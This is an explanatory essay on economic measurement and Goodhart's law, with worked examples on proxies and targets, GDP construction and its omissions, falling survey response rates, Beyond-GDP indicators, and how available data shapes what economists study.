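# Data-driven measurement in economics and the risk of optimising for what is measured

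## Goals, proxies and targets: the ideas needed to judge an economic number

Economic measurement means describing an economy in numbers, such as the prices of goods, the output of firms, the number of people in work and the time patients wait for an operation. Statistical offices, central banks, companies and schools compile these figures, and economists use them to test theories and advise governments. Most of the figures stand in for something harder to observe. People care about a price index, for example, mainly because they want to know whether their wages still buy what they bought last year.

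A figure can describe the world well for years and then become misleading once people have a reason to improve it. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists each described this problem in the second half of the twentieth century. It also matters in machine learning, where a computer repeatedly adjusts a system to raise or lower a single number.

### What counting makes possible

Examiners who judge in words can agree that two candidates are both good, but struggle to rank a hundred. A proposal at Cambridge University in 1792 was to give every answer a numerical mark, so that the totals would identify the best candidate. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reproduces a passage in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern tells this history. In her view, the marks led to targets, because people can aim at a performance once it has been measured.

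Adding up different goods requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can change which producer comes out ahead. Suppose one factory makes 1,000 large nails of ten grams each and another makes 4,000 small nails of one gram each. The second factory makes four times as many nails, but the first produces more by weight, ten kilograms against four. Economists usually add goods up by price, which is how they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of what a country produces in a year.

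Without numbers, many claims about the economy are also impossible to test. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), the British monetary economist Charles Goodhart gives an example from his doctoral thesis. He wanted to explain why the American economy rebounded so sharply after the collapse of 1907 but not after 1929. He needed monthly or quarterly figures for national income, but none were available for 1906 to 1909. Banking figures for those years were plentiful, so he wrote about money and banking instead.

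Numbers also let people make decisions about places they do not know. In the late 1960s Britain needed support from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot cover their foreign payments. As Goodhart describes it, the IMF and the borrowing country agreed on a plan for output, prices and trade. IMF economists then calculated how much domestic credit could grow if the plan held, and used the result to set quarterly ceilings. A country that broke a ceiling put its next loan instalment at risk. The ceilings were attractive because nobody in Washington had to know how any particular British bank was lending. This was also a weakness, because a national total leaves out most of what a local bank manager knows.

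### Learning, a test score and a school bonus

A *goal* is what people care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. For schools, the goal is that children learn. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal, such as a school's average score on a yearly test of reading and arithmetic. The proxy becomes a *target* when somebody attaches rewards, penalties or policy decisions to it, as a ministry does if it pays a bonus to the staff of every school that averages 70 or more.

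A test becomes a target when consequences such as a bonus depend on its result, even if the test paper stays the same. The same test can therefore be only a proxy in one district and a target in the next. This meaning is broader than the everyday one, in which a target is a level to reach, like the 70 in this example. If a ministry paid staff for each extra point, the score would also be a target.

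Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) put the first part of this into symbols in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Let $s$ be a possible state of a system, which for a school would include everything that goes on in its classrooms. The goal is a function $G(s)$ that gives each state a number for how good it really is, and the proxy is a function $M(s)$ that gives the number the measuring instrument records. A regulator who cannot observe $G$ accepts the states in which $M(s)$ is at least some threshold $c$. Everything that can go wrong comes from the difference between the two functions, or from changes in how they relate.

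Often no single $G$ exists, although the notation assumes one. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that people want education to produce satisfying lives, employable adults, curious minds and informed citizens. These aims can conflict, and most of the results appear only decades later. A committee whose members want different things may choose a test score because it is the one measure they can all understand, but improving the test will not resolve their disagreement.

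### Noise, omission and response

An economic measure can be flawed in at least three ways, each of which needs a different fix, but critics often don't say which one they mean.

Noise is the simplest. On the day of the test some children have a cold, and some happen to have revised the right chapter. The score is then learning plus luck, or $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ averages zero across schools. A ministry that picks out the highest scorers picks out good schools and lucky ones together. If both parts follow the familiar bell curve and are independent of each other, the expected level of learning in a school that scores $M$ is

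$$\bar{G} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(M - \bar{G}),$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average across schools, $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance (the spread) of true learning and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of luck. When the two variances are equal, a school that scores 40 points above average is on expectation only 20 points better, and next year's score will probably drop back accordingly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild. Higher scores still go with more learning on average, and nobody has changed what they do.

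Omission means that the proxy leaves out part of the goal. A test of reading and arithmetic measures curiosity only to the extent that curious children also read well. Sometimes a measure combines things that have opposite effects on the goal. Manheim's example is total fat intake, which is easy to understand but a poor guide to a healthy diet, because trans fats do harm and polyunsaturated fats seem to do good.

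In a single set of results, error from what a measure omits can look like random noise. Manheim observes that height correlates with skill at basketball, yet the best of the very tall players are unlikely to be the tallest. Some of that scatter is luck, and some is coordination, which height doesn't measure. Repeated measurement separates the two kinds of error. If a school averages the results of ten equivalent tests, the typical error from luck falls to about a third of its size on one test (one divided by the square root of ten), while the error from what the tests omit stays the same.

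The third fault appears only when someone uses the proxy. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking questions. Pupils then ask questions to get marks, and the lesson suffers. The teacher's observation was correct, but it came from a classroom where questions earned no marks. This fault can occur without dishonesty. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, pupils take two tests whose scores are correlated, and a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills. They then differ less in one of the traits that made the same pupils do well on both tests, so the correlation probably weakens. A teacher who alters the marks breaks the correlation more directly.

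Suppose a school's average score rises ten points in the first year of the bonus. If the cause is luck, much of the gain should disappear when pupils take a similar test a week later. If teachers have drilled the test's format, the gain should persist on a similar test but shrink on a different test of the same subjects. Pupils may also have become better at reading and arithmetic while the school dropped science lessons from the timetable. Neither check would detect that loss, so someone also has to look at what the test leaves out.

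### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern each claimed

Writers on this subject usually cite a "law", and they tend to treat three separate statements as one.

Goodhart's law is about statistical relations. By 1975 several central banks, including Britain's, had begun to guide policy by the growth of the money supply, and the relations they depended on had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls telling a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". He calls this a humorous throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In his 1997 memoir he worded it more strongly, saying that the regularity "will collapse" whenever a government seeks to rely on it.

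Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the idea with the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in one year may predict births a year or so later, because many couples buy rings, marry and have children. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. Ring sales predict births only while couples have no reason to change their behaviour.

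Goodhart's sentence is false if taken literally. Unintended Consequences reports a counterexample from the economics writer Noah Smith. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and the relation held after governments promoted hand-washing by law and in schools. The likely reason is that hand-washing prevents infection, whereas buying a ring does not cause a birth. If the authorities had rewarded kitchens for signed hand-washing logs, the logs might well have become as unreliable an indicator as ring purchases. Goodhart's law is best read as a tendency that is strongest where the relation depends on habits people can easily change.

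The American psychologist Donald Campbell set out his law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on evaluating social programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the likelier it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This second claim goes well beyond Goodhart's law, because it concerns damage to the schooling or policing itself. Campbell put his law forward "at least for the U.S. scene" and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. But he thought the problem might be universal, and pointed to studies of the harm that production goals had done in Soviet industry. In one of his American cases, a schools programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores, and the contractors taught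 the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

Most people now quote Strathern's version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on audit in British universities. A year earlier, Hoskin (1996) had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and had called this Goodhart's law. Strathern used the example of examinations, arguing that the more everyone expects a good result, the worse an examination becomes at telling candidates apart. If marks that once ran from 40 to 90 now run from 85 to 90, one lucky guess can move a candidate past much of the class.

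One of these claims can be true without the others. In Steele's example, a relation breaks but nothing becomes corrupt. An examination can lose its ability to rank candidates because all of them have learned the material, which fits Strathern's sentence but is good for the goal. Only the second half of Campbell's statement implies that the activity itself gets worse. People who quote Strathern as proof that targets do harm are therefore relying on Campbell's conclusion, which needs separate evidence in each case.

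There is a small dispute over whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference, and he made related remarks as early as about 1969. Jeff Rodamar examined the question in 2018 and concluded that Campbell was first. Manheim cites him and agrees, though Manheim and Garrabrant say only that Campbell "arguably" has precedence. Complaints about performance measures are older than both laws, and Campbell cited a 1956 essay on the harmful effects of such measures. The two laws concern different things, so which came first matters less than the dispute might suggest.

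### Objective functions and the method of least squares

Statistical and machine-learning procedures, like people, can push a number up or down. The number a procedure is set to minimise or maximise is its *objective function*. The standard example comes from least squares, the usual way of fitting a straight line to data.

Take three pupils who had one, two and three hours of tutoring and then scored 52, 54 and 62. No straight line passes through all three points, so any line will miss somewhere. Write the line as $a + bx$, where $x$ is hours of tutoring. For each pupil, take the actual score $y$, subtract the score that the line predicts, and square the difference. The objective function is the sum of these squares:

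$$Q(a,b) = \sum_i (y_i - a - b x_i)^2.$$

The least-squares line has the $a$ and $b$ that make $Q$ as small as possible. For these pupils it is $46 + 5x$, which predicts 51, 56 and 61. The misses are 1, −2 and 1, so $Q$ is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The line $47 + 5x$ passes through the first and third points but misses the second by 3, so its $Q$ is 9 and it is the worse line by this standard.

Squaring is a choice, however. It gives large misses much more weight, so one miss of 4 counts as much as sixteen misses of 1. If the analyst adds up the sizes of the misses without squaring them, the first line scores 4 and the second scores 3, so the second line is the better fit. Which line is "best" for the same data therefore depends on the number that somebody decided to minimise.

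Much of machine learning works on the same principle at a far larger scale. A modern AI system may have billions of adjustable values in place of $a$ and $b$, and a computer changes them in small steps, each in a direction that should improve the objective function. As with least squares, the purpose behind the number is not part of the calculation. The $y$ in the least squares formula is a column of test scores, whatever the researcher hoped to learn about education.

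Suppose a school district fits such a line to decide how much tutoring to buy. Luck in the scores is manageable because, with enough pupils, the good and bad days roughly cancel. The data don't include curiosity, so even a line that fits perfectly can provide no information about it. If the district then starts to pay tutors by the score, they may teach differently from the tutors in the old data. The line will still have the smallest $Q$ for the pupils tutored before the change, but it may predict badly for those tutored afterwards.

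## How GDP is built and what it leaves out

GDP is probably the most standardised number in economics. Statisticians developed the national accounts behind it in the 1930s and 1940s to track the Great Depression and plan for war (World Economic Forum, 2016). The first worldwide rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA), dates from 1953 (van de Ven, 2022), and the latest edition from 2025. Common rules let people compare countries. They also settle many questions that have more than one reasonable answer, such as whether looking after a child counts as production.

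### What counts as production

Adding up everything that firms sell would count the same goods several times. Suppose a farmer sells wheat for £100 to a miller, who sells the flour for £150 to a baker, who sells the bread for £300. Sales come to £550, but the country has only £300 worth of bread. Statisticians therefore count the *value added* at each stage, which is £100, £50 and £150. They can reach the same £300 by adding up what final customers spend, or what workers and owners earn at all three stages.

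The SNA also defines what counts as production. It includes nearly everything people produce for sale, as well as goods that households make for themselves, such as potatoes a farmer grows to eat. It excludes unpaid services within a household, such as cooking and childcare, partly because this work has no price. Also, if it counted as production, almost every adult would count as employed, and the unemployment rate would be of little use.

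Suppose Ana and Ben live in separate households and each have a small child. Each does 1,000 hours of paid work a year at £15 an hour, and spends another 1,000 hours looking after their own child. Together they add £30,000 to GDP. They then agree to look after each other's child for those 1,000 hours instead, at £10 an hour. Each pays the other £10,000, so neither has more money than before. The children get the same hours of care, of the same quality. But the care is now a paid service, so GDP rises by £20,000 to £50,000.

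Correcting for inflation doesn't remove the increase, because no price has changed. The pair used to produce £30,000 in 2,000 hours of paid work, or £15 an hour, and now produce £50,000 in 4,000 hours, or £12.50 an hour. Their measured output has grown by two thirds and their measured productivity has fallen by a sixth, though the only real change is likely to be a larger tax bill.

Actual households rarely swap like this. When a parent pays a nursery and takes a job, the job usually adds something new, so only the part of the rise in GDP that replaces unpaid care is illusory. Measurement can also go wrong when paid work becomes unpaid. Noema's *The Urgent Need For Revolutionizing Economic Statistics* gives the example of self-checkout, where shoppers do the work that cashiers were paid to do. The shop's sales per employee rise, but the shoppers' time is not counted.

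### Prices as weights

Prices put unlike things into one unit across the whole economy, as weight did for the two nail factories. But they record what people pay, which can be a poor guide to how much good a purchase does. *Measuring natural resources*, a guide from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes national accounts as measuring exchange value, not welfare value. If a household spends £500 a year on tap water and £500 on a watch, both add the same amount to GDP, even though the household would give up the watch first.

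Some things inside the production boundary have no price, so statisticians have to estimate one. The largest case is housing, where they estimate what homeowners would pay to rent a home like their own and count it as if the owners paid it to themselves. Without this *imputed rent*, GDP would fall whenever tenants bought the homes they lived in. State schools and police forces don't sell their services, so statisticians value those services mainly by what they cost to provide, which means that money a school wastes still counts as output.

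### Inflation and revision

A rise in spending can come from more goods or from higher prices, and only the first counts as real growth. Suppose people spend £1,000 on phone services one year and £1,050 the next. If prices rose by 2%, real output is £1,050 divided by 1.02, or about £1,029, which is growth of 2.9%. But if the same contract now includes far more data, statisticians may decide that the price fell by 10% after allowing for quality. Real output is then £1,050 divided by 0.9, or about £1,167, which is growth of nearly 17% on the same spending.

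*It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth* (Riley, 2025), an article for the IMF's magazine, describes how measured productivity in information and communication services stagnated in several rich countries after the 2008 financial crisis, just as mobile data use was growing rapidly. Richard Heys of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) worked with engineers and academics on a better price measure, which showed telecoms prices falling sharply. Together with other changes of method, the new measure reduced the estimated slowdown in UK productivity growth by a quarter of a percentage point. Most of the slowdown remained, which counts against the idea that it was mainly a measurement error.

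GDP figures also change long after publication. Early estimates rest on partial data, and statisticians revise them as tax returns and annual surveys arrive. Larger revisions come from *rebasing*, when a statistical office updates its data on which industries make up the economy. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025) reports that Nigeria waited 20 years to rebase, and that doing so raised its measured GDP by almost 60%. The revision didn't make Nigerians richer, but it changed every ratio with GDP as the denominator, such as debt or tax revenue as a share of GDP.

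### Forests, incomes and free services

GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract the wear on machines or the depletion of natural resources. A country that fells a natural forest and sells the timber adds the sale to its GDP. The 2008 SNA recorded the loss of the forest in a separate account of changes in assets, so the loss did not reduce any measure of output. The 2025 edition treats depletion as a cost of production, like the wear on a machine (Singh, 2025). Subtracting both costs from GDP gives *net domestic product* (NDP).

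GDP can grow while net domestic product (NDP) shrinks. Suppose an oil-producing country has a GDP of 100, with 12 of wear on equipment and 10 of oil depletion, so its NDP is 78. The next year it pumps faster, and GDP rises to 104. Wear is still 12, but depletion rises to 16, which leaves an NDP of 76. GDP has grown by 4% while NDP has shrunk by about 2.6%.

The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024), which oversees the SNA, recommended treating growth in NDP as the "conceptually preferred" measure of economic growth, for use alongside GDP growth. It is unclear how much attention this will get, since governments have until 2030 to fully implement the new rules and GDP remains the headline measure. NDP also leaves out damage that doesn't appear as the loss of an asset, such as asthma from dirty air. The 2025 edition of the SNA keeps unpaid childcare outside the production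 boundary, so Ana and Ben can still raise GDP by swapping.

GDP does not reflect inequality because it is a sum. In a village where one person earns £100,000 and nine earn £20,000 each, total income is £280,000. A £20,000 rise for the richest person increases that total by about 7%, and so does a £20,000 rise for one of the others, whose income would double. Averaging the ten people's own growth rates gives 2% in the first case and 10% in the second, because it gives equal weight to each person rather than to each pound.

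Free digital services, such as search engines and social media, are harder to judge. Household consumption in the accounts excludes them because users pay nothing, yet people in experiments say they would pay for them. Paul Schreyer of the OECD has proposed treating social media as an input into leisure that households produce for themselves. Riley cites preliminary research that puts the value of such digital leisure in Britain at 8% of GDP. Even if all of that value had emerged over 20 years, it would have added only about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. It's also debatable whether it belongs in GDP, since GDP didn't count the value of evenings people enjoyed with friends before social media existed.

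Riley argues that assessments of the world's economies may be off by trillions of dollars. Part of this is mismeasurement of things that GDP is supposed to include. In many rich countries, firms invest at least as much in software, databases and ways of organising work as in buildings and factories. By one estimate she cites, half of that intangible investment is really investment in data, which the accounts are only starting to include under the 2025 SNA. Multinationals also move intellectual property and its revenue to low-tax countries, so GDP can record production far from where people do the work. Ireland and Denmark increasingly publish other totals beside GDP for this reason. Digital leisure, by contrast, lies outside the definition of GDP, and adding it would change what GDP means, so not all of Riley's trillions would be errors in the existing figures.

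### Fewer people answer the surveys

Much of the data behind economic statistics comes from surveys, and fewer people now answer them. One example is Britain's Labour Force Survey, the source of the unemployment rate. *Eroding Participation in Labor Force Surveys* (Fotopoulou, Kejji and colleagues, 2026) cites a study showing that the survey's response rate fell from 79% in 1993 to 58% by 2008. In 2023 the rate dropped below 15% (Kroese). The ONS suspended its publications from the survey between October 2023 and February 2024, and later withdrew their status as accredited official statistics (ONS, 2026).

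A low response rate doesn't by itself make a figure wrong. Let $r$ be the share of people who respond, $p_R$ the employment rate among them, $p_N$ the rate among everyone else and $p$ the true rate for the whole population. The error from non-response is

$$p_R - p = (1-r)(p_R - p_N).$$

If employment is one percentage point lower among people who respond than among those who don't, the survey understates it by about 0.2 points when 79% respond and by 0.75 points when 25% do. A larger sample reduces random variation in the figure but not this error, because the response rate and the gap between the groups stay the same. To correct for it, statisticians give more weight to the age, sex and regional groups that respond less. This works only to the extent that people who refuse resemble respondents of the same age, sex and region.

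Payroll tax records can be used to check survey estimates of employment. In *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026) report on an ONS project that linked these records to survey responses and then reweighted the survey to match them. The method raised the employment rate for the start of 2024 by 0.8 points, or roughly a third of a million people. It lowered the rate at the peak of the pandemic, made little difference throughout 2025, and affected unemployment much less. They describe the work as a proof of concept, but it suggests that the post-pandemic rise in the number of people neither working nor looking for work, which worried British politicians, may have been smaller than the official series showed.

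The survey has partly recovered. The ONS raised the incentives for taking part, hired interviewers and enlarged the sample, and by early 2026 the number of responses was close to its pre-pandemic level. But the response rate in Great Britain was still 25.1%, according to the ONS. In November 2026 the ONS announced that unemployment had fallen by 0.3 points to 4.6%, and said this was partly due to changes in which households were in the sample. The number of employees on payrolls fell by 32,000 over the same quarter, according to FE News' *ONS Labour Market November 2026* (2026). The ONS has delayed the planned switch to a replacement survey from November 2026 to 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from James Benford* (2026).

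The LFS measures jobs and hours rather than output, so its faults distort productivity estimates more than GDP estimates. The Living Costs and Food Survey bears more directly on GDP because it records household spending. Its response rate fell from 43% in 2017/18 to 28% in 2023/24, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annex A*.

Low survey response is a common problem, and Britain is an extreme case. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* reports that the household survey behind the US unemployment rate had a response rate of 64% in November 2025, the lowest in recent history. Fotopoulou and colleagues compared labour force surveys in 39 mostly rich countries between 2013 and 2019. Response rates fell by about 1.5 percentage points a year on average where taking part was voluntary, but barely changed where it was compulsory. Compulsion may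 not explain the difference, because the two groups of countries may also differ in other ways, such as trust in government. Luxembourg offers a better test, though it is only one country. It made participation compulsory in 2015, and its response rate rose sharply and stayed high.

### From Kuznets to "Counting What Counts"

Better surveys would make GDP more accurate, but it would still not measure how well people live. The economist Simon Kuznets made this point to the US Congress in 1934, when he presented the first official estimates of American national income. He wrote that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above", as quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026). People who quote him often omit "as defined above", but the phrase shows that he was objecting to a particular definition. He had just explained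 that his figures showed neither how income was distributed nor how hard and unpleasant the work was, and he later argued for a definition that would exclude spending such as armaments.

The French president Nicolas Sarkozy set up a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. In 2009 it called for official statistics to shift their emphasis from production to people's well-being, including whether that well-being could last.

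In May 2026 the United Nations followed with *Counting What Counts* (2026), by its High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which included Stiglitz. The report proposes 31 indicators for countries to publish beside GDP. Five cover peace, human rights and the planet, such as deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions. Fourteen describe life now, from healthy life expectancy to how many people felt lonely for much of the previous day. Six cover inequality and poverty, and the last six track what a society passes on, including its natural assets and how far people trust one another. One indicator, the share of time people spend on unpaid domestic and care work, would record Ana and Ben's swap as a fall in unpaid work, without implying that anybody was better off.

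Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data. Timeliness is a bigger obstacle, because GDP comes out every quarter while several of the proposed indicators currently arrive two to four years late. A government using them would have to wait until after the next election to learn whether last year's budget helped.

### A dashboard or a single index

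An *index* combines several indicators into one number, so it can show whether a country is better off overall when health improves and air quality gets worse. However, someone first has to decide how much each indicator counts. A *dashboard* lists the indicators without combining them, so it can't show the overall change. The expert group wanted a headline index to go with its dashboard but could not agree on one.

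The ranking of countries on a combined index can depend on how its components are weighted. Suppose country A scores 80 out of 100 on income and 50 on health, while country B scores 60 and 66. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 63. If health counts for 60% and income for 40%, B leads by 63.6 to 62. A newspaper reader who sees only the ranking can't tell that it depended on the choice of weights.

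Every method of choosing weights involves a judgement about what matters. The UN's Human Development Index weights its dimensions equally, which is easy to explain but, as the expert group admits, essentially arbitrary. Statistical techniques can derive weights from how indicators vary together, but two closely correlated indicators can both be trivial. Experts can set the weights, but the result then depends on which experts are chosen. Researchers can also estimate the trade-offs people would make, for instance from how their life satisfaction varies with income and health. The group favours this approach for a broad index it explored, but the estimates don't yet exist for many parts of well-being. GDP is also weighted, by market prices, which give more influence to people with more money to spend.

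The 2009 commission made a good case for reporting some numbers separately, since a dial that added a car's speed to the fuel left in its tank wouldn't help the driver. But a government still has to choose between hospitals and clean air. A dashboard of separate indicators leaves that choice to politics, which is arguably where it belongs, though with 31 indicators a minister can nearly always find a few that have improved. The weight given to each goal is then implied only by the budget, where voters may find it harder to see than in a published formula. A sensible compromise is to publish an index with its weights and the rankings that other plausible weights would give. If one country ranks first under all of them, its lead doesn't depend on which of those weights is used.

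### The case for GDP

Defenders of GDP reply that its designers meant it to measure production, so much of this criticism is misdirected. Daniel Sichel defends it on those terms in *Productivity Measurement*. The point is fair, but the economist Diane Coyle observes in the IMF's *GDP Falling Short* (2017) that nearly everyone treats GDP as a measure of welfare anyway. A government that campaigns on its growth record, for example, is using GDP as a proxy for how well people live.

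GDP is a defensible proxy. As Coyle (2017) points out in *Rethinking GDP*, growth is closely linked to the availability of jobs and income. It has also paid for schools, hospitals and sewers, and the expert group accepts that it has indirectly contributed to longer lives and lower infant mortality. The link is looser in already rich places. In Northern America, healthy life expectancy began to stagnate in the early 2010s and was declining even before the pandemic, while GDP per person kept growing. In poor countries, too, GDP can rise while particular parts of the goal get worse. In Eastern Africa, median GDP per person rose from $509 to $846 from the early 2000s onwards, while an index of how intact the region's biodiversity is fell from 73% to 68%.

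GDP's strongest advantage may be administrative. Its long, comparable series are convenient for researchers, which influences what they study, and governments need a common measure when they make commitments to one another. European Union rules, for example, set a reference limit of 3% of GDP for budget deficits. A country with a deficit of €16 billion and a GDP of €500 billion is over the limit, at 3.2%. Nobody could write an equivalent rule using 31 indicators without first agreeing on their weights. The rule also gives officials a motive to inflate growth figures, since a GDP figure of €540 billion would put the same €16 billion deficit just under 3%.

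## How available data steers what economists study

A doctoral student who wants to explain economic growth can download decades of GDP figures in an afternoon. Finding out why the managers of one bank ignored a risk may take a year of interviews, and the result may then be hard to publish. Projects of the first kind can therefore become much more common without anyone forbidding the second.

### Akerlof's "sins of omission"

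Akerlof (2020) argues in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* that economics rewards "hard" research and disfavours "soft" research. Hard research is precise, and usually means mathematical models and statistical tests. Soft research includes interviews, case studies and ethnography, in which a researcher spends months observing how a group of people live or work. Akerlof sees value in hard research, but objects that economists ignore important problems that are difficult to study that way. In the slides for an earlier talk, *Sins of Omission*, Akerlof (2017) described this as a multitask problem, in which rewards for one part of a job draw effort away from the rest.

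Omissions are harder to notice than errors. A wrong estimate may provoke a correction, but no referee ever receives the paper that nobody wrote.

Akerlof's main example is the financial crash of 2008. The standard macroeconomic models at the time derived the behaviour of the whole economy from simple assumptions about how households and firms make choices. Many economists studied departures from these assumptions, but usually one at a time to keep the effect of each clear, whereas the crash involved several departures interacting. Akerlof thinks statistical analysis wouldn't have helped much either. Few institutions are large enough for their trouble to set off a wave of forced selling, so there was little data on them, and managers tended to hide the big risks they took. He thinks economists needed to look at the evidence more like detectives, but had little incentive to do so.

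The example is persuasive about what the usual methods missed, but it is weaker evidence that soft methods would have done better, because managers who hid risks from investors might also have hidden them from an ethnographer.

His other large example is motivation. In the textbook account, a shopper chooses the mix of apples and oranges that gives the most satisfaction for the money. Akerlof argues in INET's *George Akerlof* (2020), a podcast interview, that people act on the stories they tell themselves when they decide. For instance, he wants economists to study both global warming and why people tell themselves the stories they do about it. The effect of a fuel tax on petrol sales is much easier to estimate than the beliefs that lead voters to reject the tax.

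Akerlof argues that this bias persists because the people who decide on publication and promotion favour work like their own. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) modelled this idea in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*. Their model has two paradigms, or general approaches to a subject, one of which describes reality better, and tenured scientists favour candidates who share their paradigm. Whether the worse paradigm persists depends heavily on *power*, the probability that an unbiased committee would deny tenure to one of its followers.

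A simplified example shows why power matters. Suppose 80% of tenured staff follow the worse paradigm, and so do 80% of the candidates they train. On the evidence alone, committees would give tenure to 60% of candidates from the better paradigm and 50% from the worse. The worse paradigm's share of newly tenured staff would fall to 77%. If each assessor also raised the chances of like-minded candidates by ten percentage points and lowered those of rivals by ten, the share would be 81%, slightly above its level among existing staff. If the evidence were clearer, and only 30% of the worse paradigm's candidates would pass on merit, the share would fall to 73% despite the same favouritism.

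Economists can rarely run a decisive experiment on a whole economy, so power may well be low on the largest questions. But the model applies to hard methods only by analogy, because they aren't a false paradigm. It explains how a preference for them could outlast its usefulness, but doesn't show that this has happened.

### Which countries economists study

In *U.S. and them*, Das, Do and colleagues (2013) counted 76,046 empirical economics papers from 1985 to 2005 by the country they studied. Countries with more people and more wealth attracted more research. After controlling for data quality, governance and the use of English, they estimated an elasticity of research with respect to wealth of 0.32. A country with twice the income per person therefore has about 25% more research, and one with ten times the income has about twice as much. The United States gets an enormous amount of attention,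 roughly as much as its size and wealth would predict.

The estimate already allows for data quality, so a shortage of good statistics can't easily explain the whole pattern. Rich countries also have more universities and more money for research.

The United States does stand out in the "top five", the most prestigious journals in economics. Only 1.5% of papers about other countries appeared in them. Papers about the United States were 2.5 percentage points more likely to appear there, even after Das and colleagues accounted for the authors' institutions and fields. They found no such advantage in the next tier of general journals, where papers about Britain and Europe did better. Better American data may explain part of the top-five gap. Whatever the cause, an economist whose promotion depends on a top-five paper has a reason to study the United States rather than Kenya.

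*Missing Evidence* (Stacy, Kitzmüller and colleagues, 2024), a more recent World Bank study, looked at academic research more widely. It analysed over a million articles and found that the number written about a country was strongly correlated with the country's income per person, its population and the quality of its national statistical system. The researchers trained a program to recognise which articles used data, using 3,500 articles that people had classified by hand. The program's country totals had a correlation of 0.99 with the totals from the human classification.

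Data for districts or regions within a country appeared particularly important. A likely reason is that many current methods compare places where a policy applied with places where it didn't, and a single national figure doesn't allow that comparison.

These are correlations, and the influence could run both ways, since a country with many researchers has more people demanding good statistics. Having plenty of data also doesn't guarantee much research. The World Bank team calls countries with plenty of data but little research "data swamps", and those with little data but a lot of research "data oases". Stacy and colleagues conclude that many poorer countries would benefit most from producing more data, while many richer ones need more people to use the data they have.

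### How good data can stop a search

Data can narrow research even when it is accurate and free to everyone. The "streetlight effect" is named after an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2025) shows that even a group of entirely rational people can do the same thing.

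A numerical example from their model shows how. Five people face five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone picks a project, learns what all the chosen projects were worth, and then picks again. Several people can pick the same project, and each gets its full value, much as many scientists can build on one discovery.

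If nobody knows anything at the start, the five people spread out over the five projects, and each can expect 3.6 from the first round. By the second round the group has seen all five projects, and the chance that at least one is worth 15 is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. Each person can expect about 11.0 from the second round and 14.6 in total.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 6. Choosing it twice pays 12. A person who tries an unknown project in the first round gives up 2.4 on average. In return there is a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15 and earning 9 more in the second round:

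$$6 - 3.6 = 2.4 \;>\; 0.2 \times (15 - 6) = 1.8.$$

So nobody searches, and each person ends up with 12, when they could have expected 14.6 if they had known nothing. If one person found the best project, all five could switch to it. A search is therefore worth 9 to the group, or 1.8 per person, but the searcher bears the whole cost and counts only their own 1.8.

The trap arises only with fairly particular numbers. If the best project were worth 17, searching would be worthwhile even for one person acting alone. If it were extremely rare, settling for the project worth 6 would be right for the group as well. Competition also weakens the effect, because people have to look elsewhere once a project is too crowded to be worthwhile.

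Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model online with 180 participants in December 2024. Groups of five searched five mountains for topazes, rubies and diamonds. When the game showed everyone the location of a ruby, the middle-valued gem, groups earned about 5% less than with no information. In rounds that contained a diamond, showing the ruby lowered the chance that anyone found the diamond by 56 percentage points (given as "56%" in the text, but the regression measures points). Showing a topaz made no significant difference. The share of hidden mountains that groups explored fell by 39 points after a ruby and by 81 after a diamond, so some players kept searching where the model predicts none would. When only the first player on each mountain earned anything, seeing the ruby no longer reduced searching.

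The evidence from actual research comes from genetics. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Scientists followed that lead and didn't identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel disease, produced only weak leads, and scientists searched more widely. They found the cause in 1991, eight years earlier than for Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received similar numbers of publications.

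The paper's introduction reports the same pattern across 3,864 diseases. Those with a middling lead before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only poor leads, and the breakthrough took 2.8 years longer on average. The paper's tables cover 5,519 diseases and show smaller effects in the same direction, about 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years, so the larger figures need caution.

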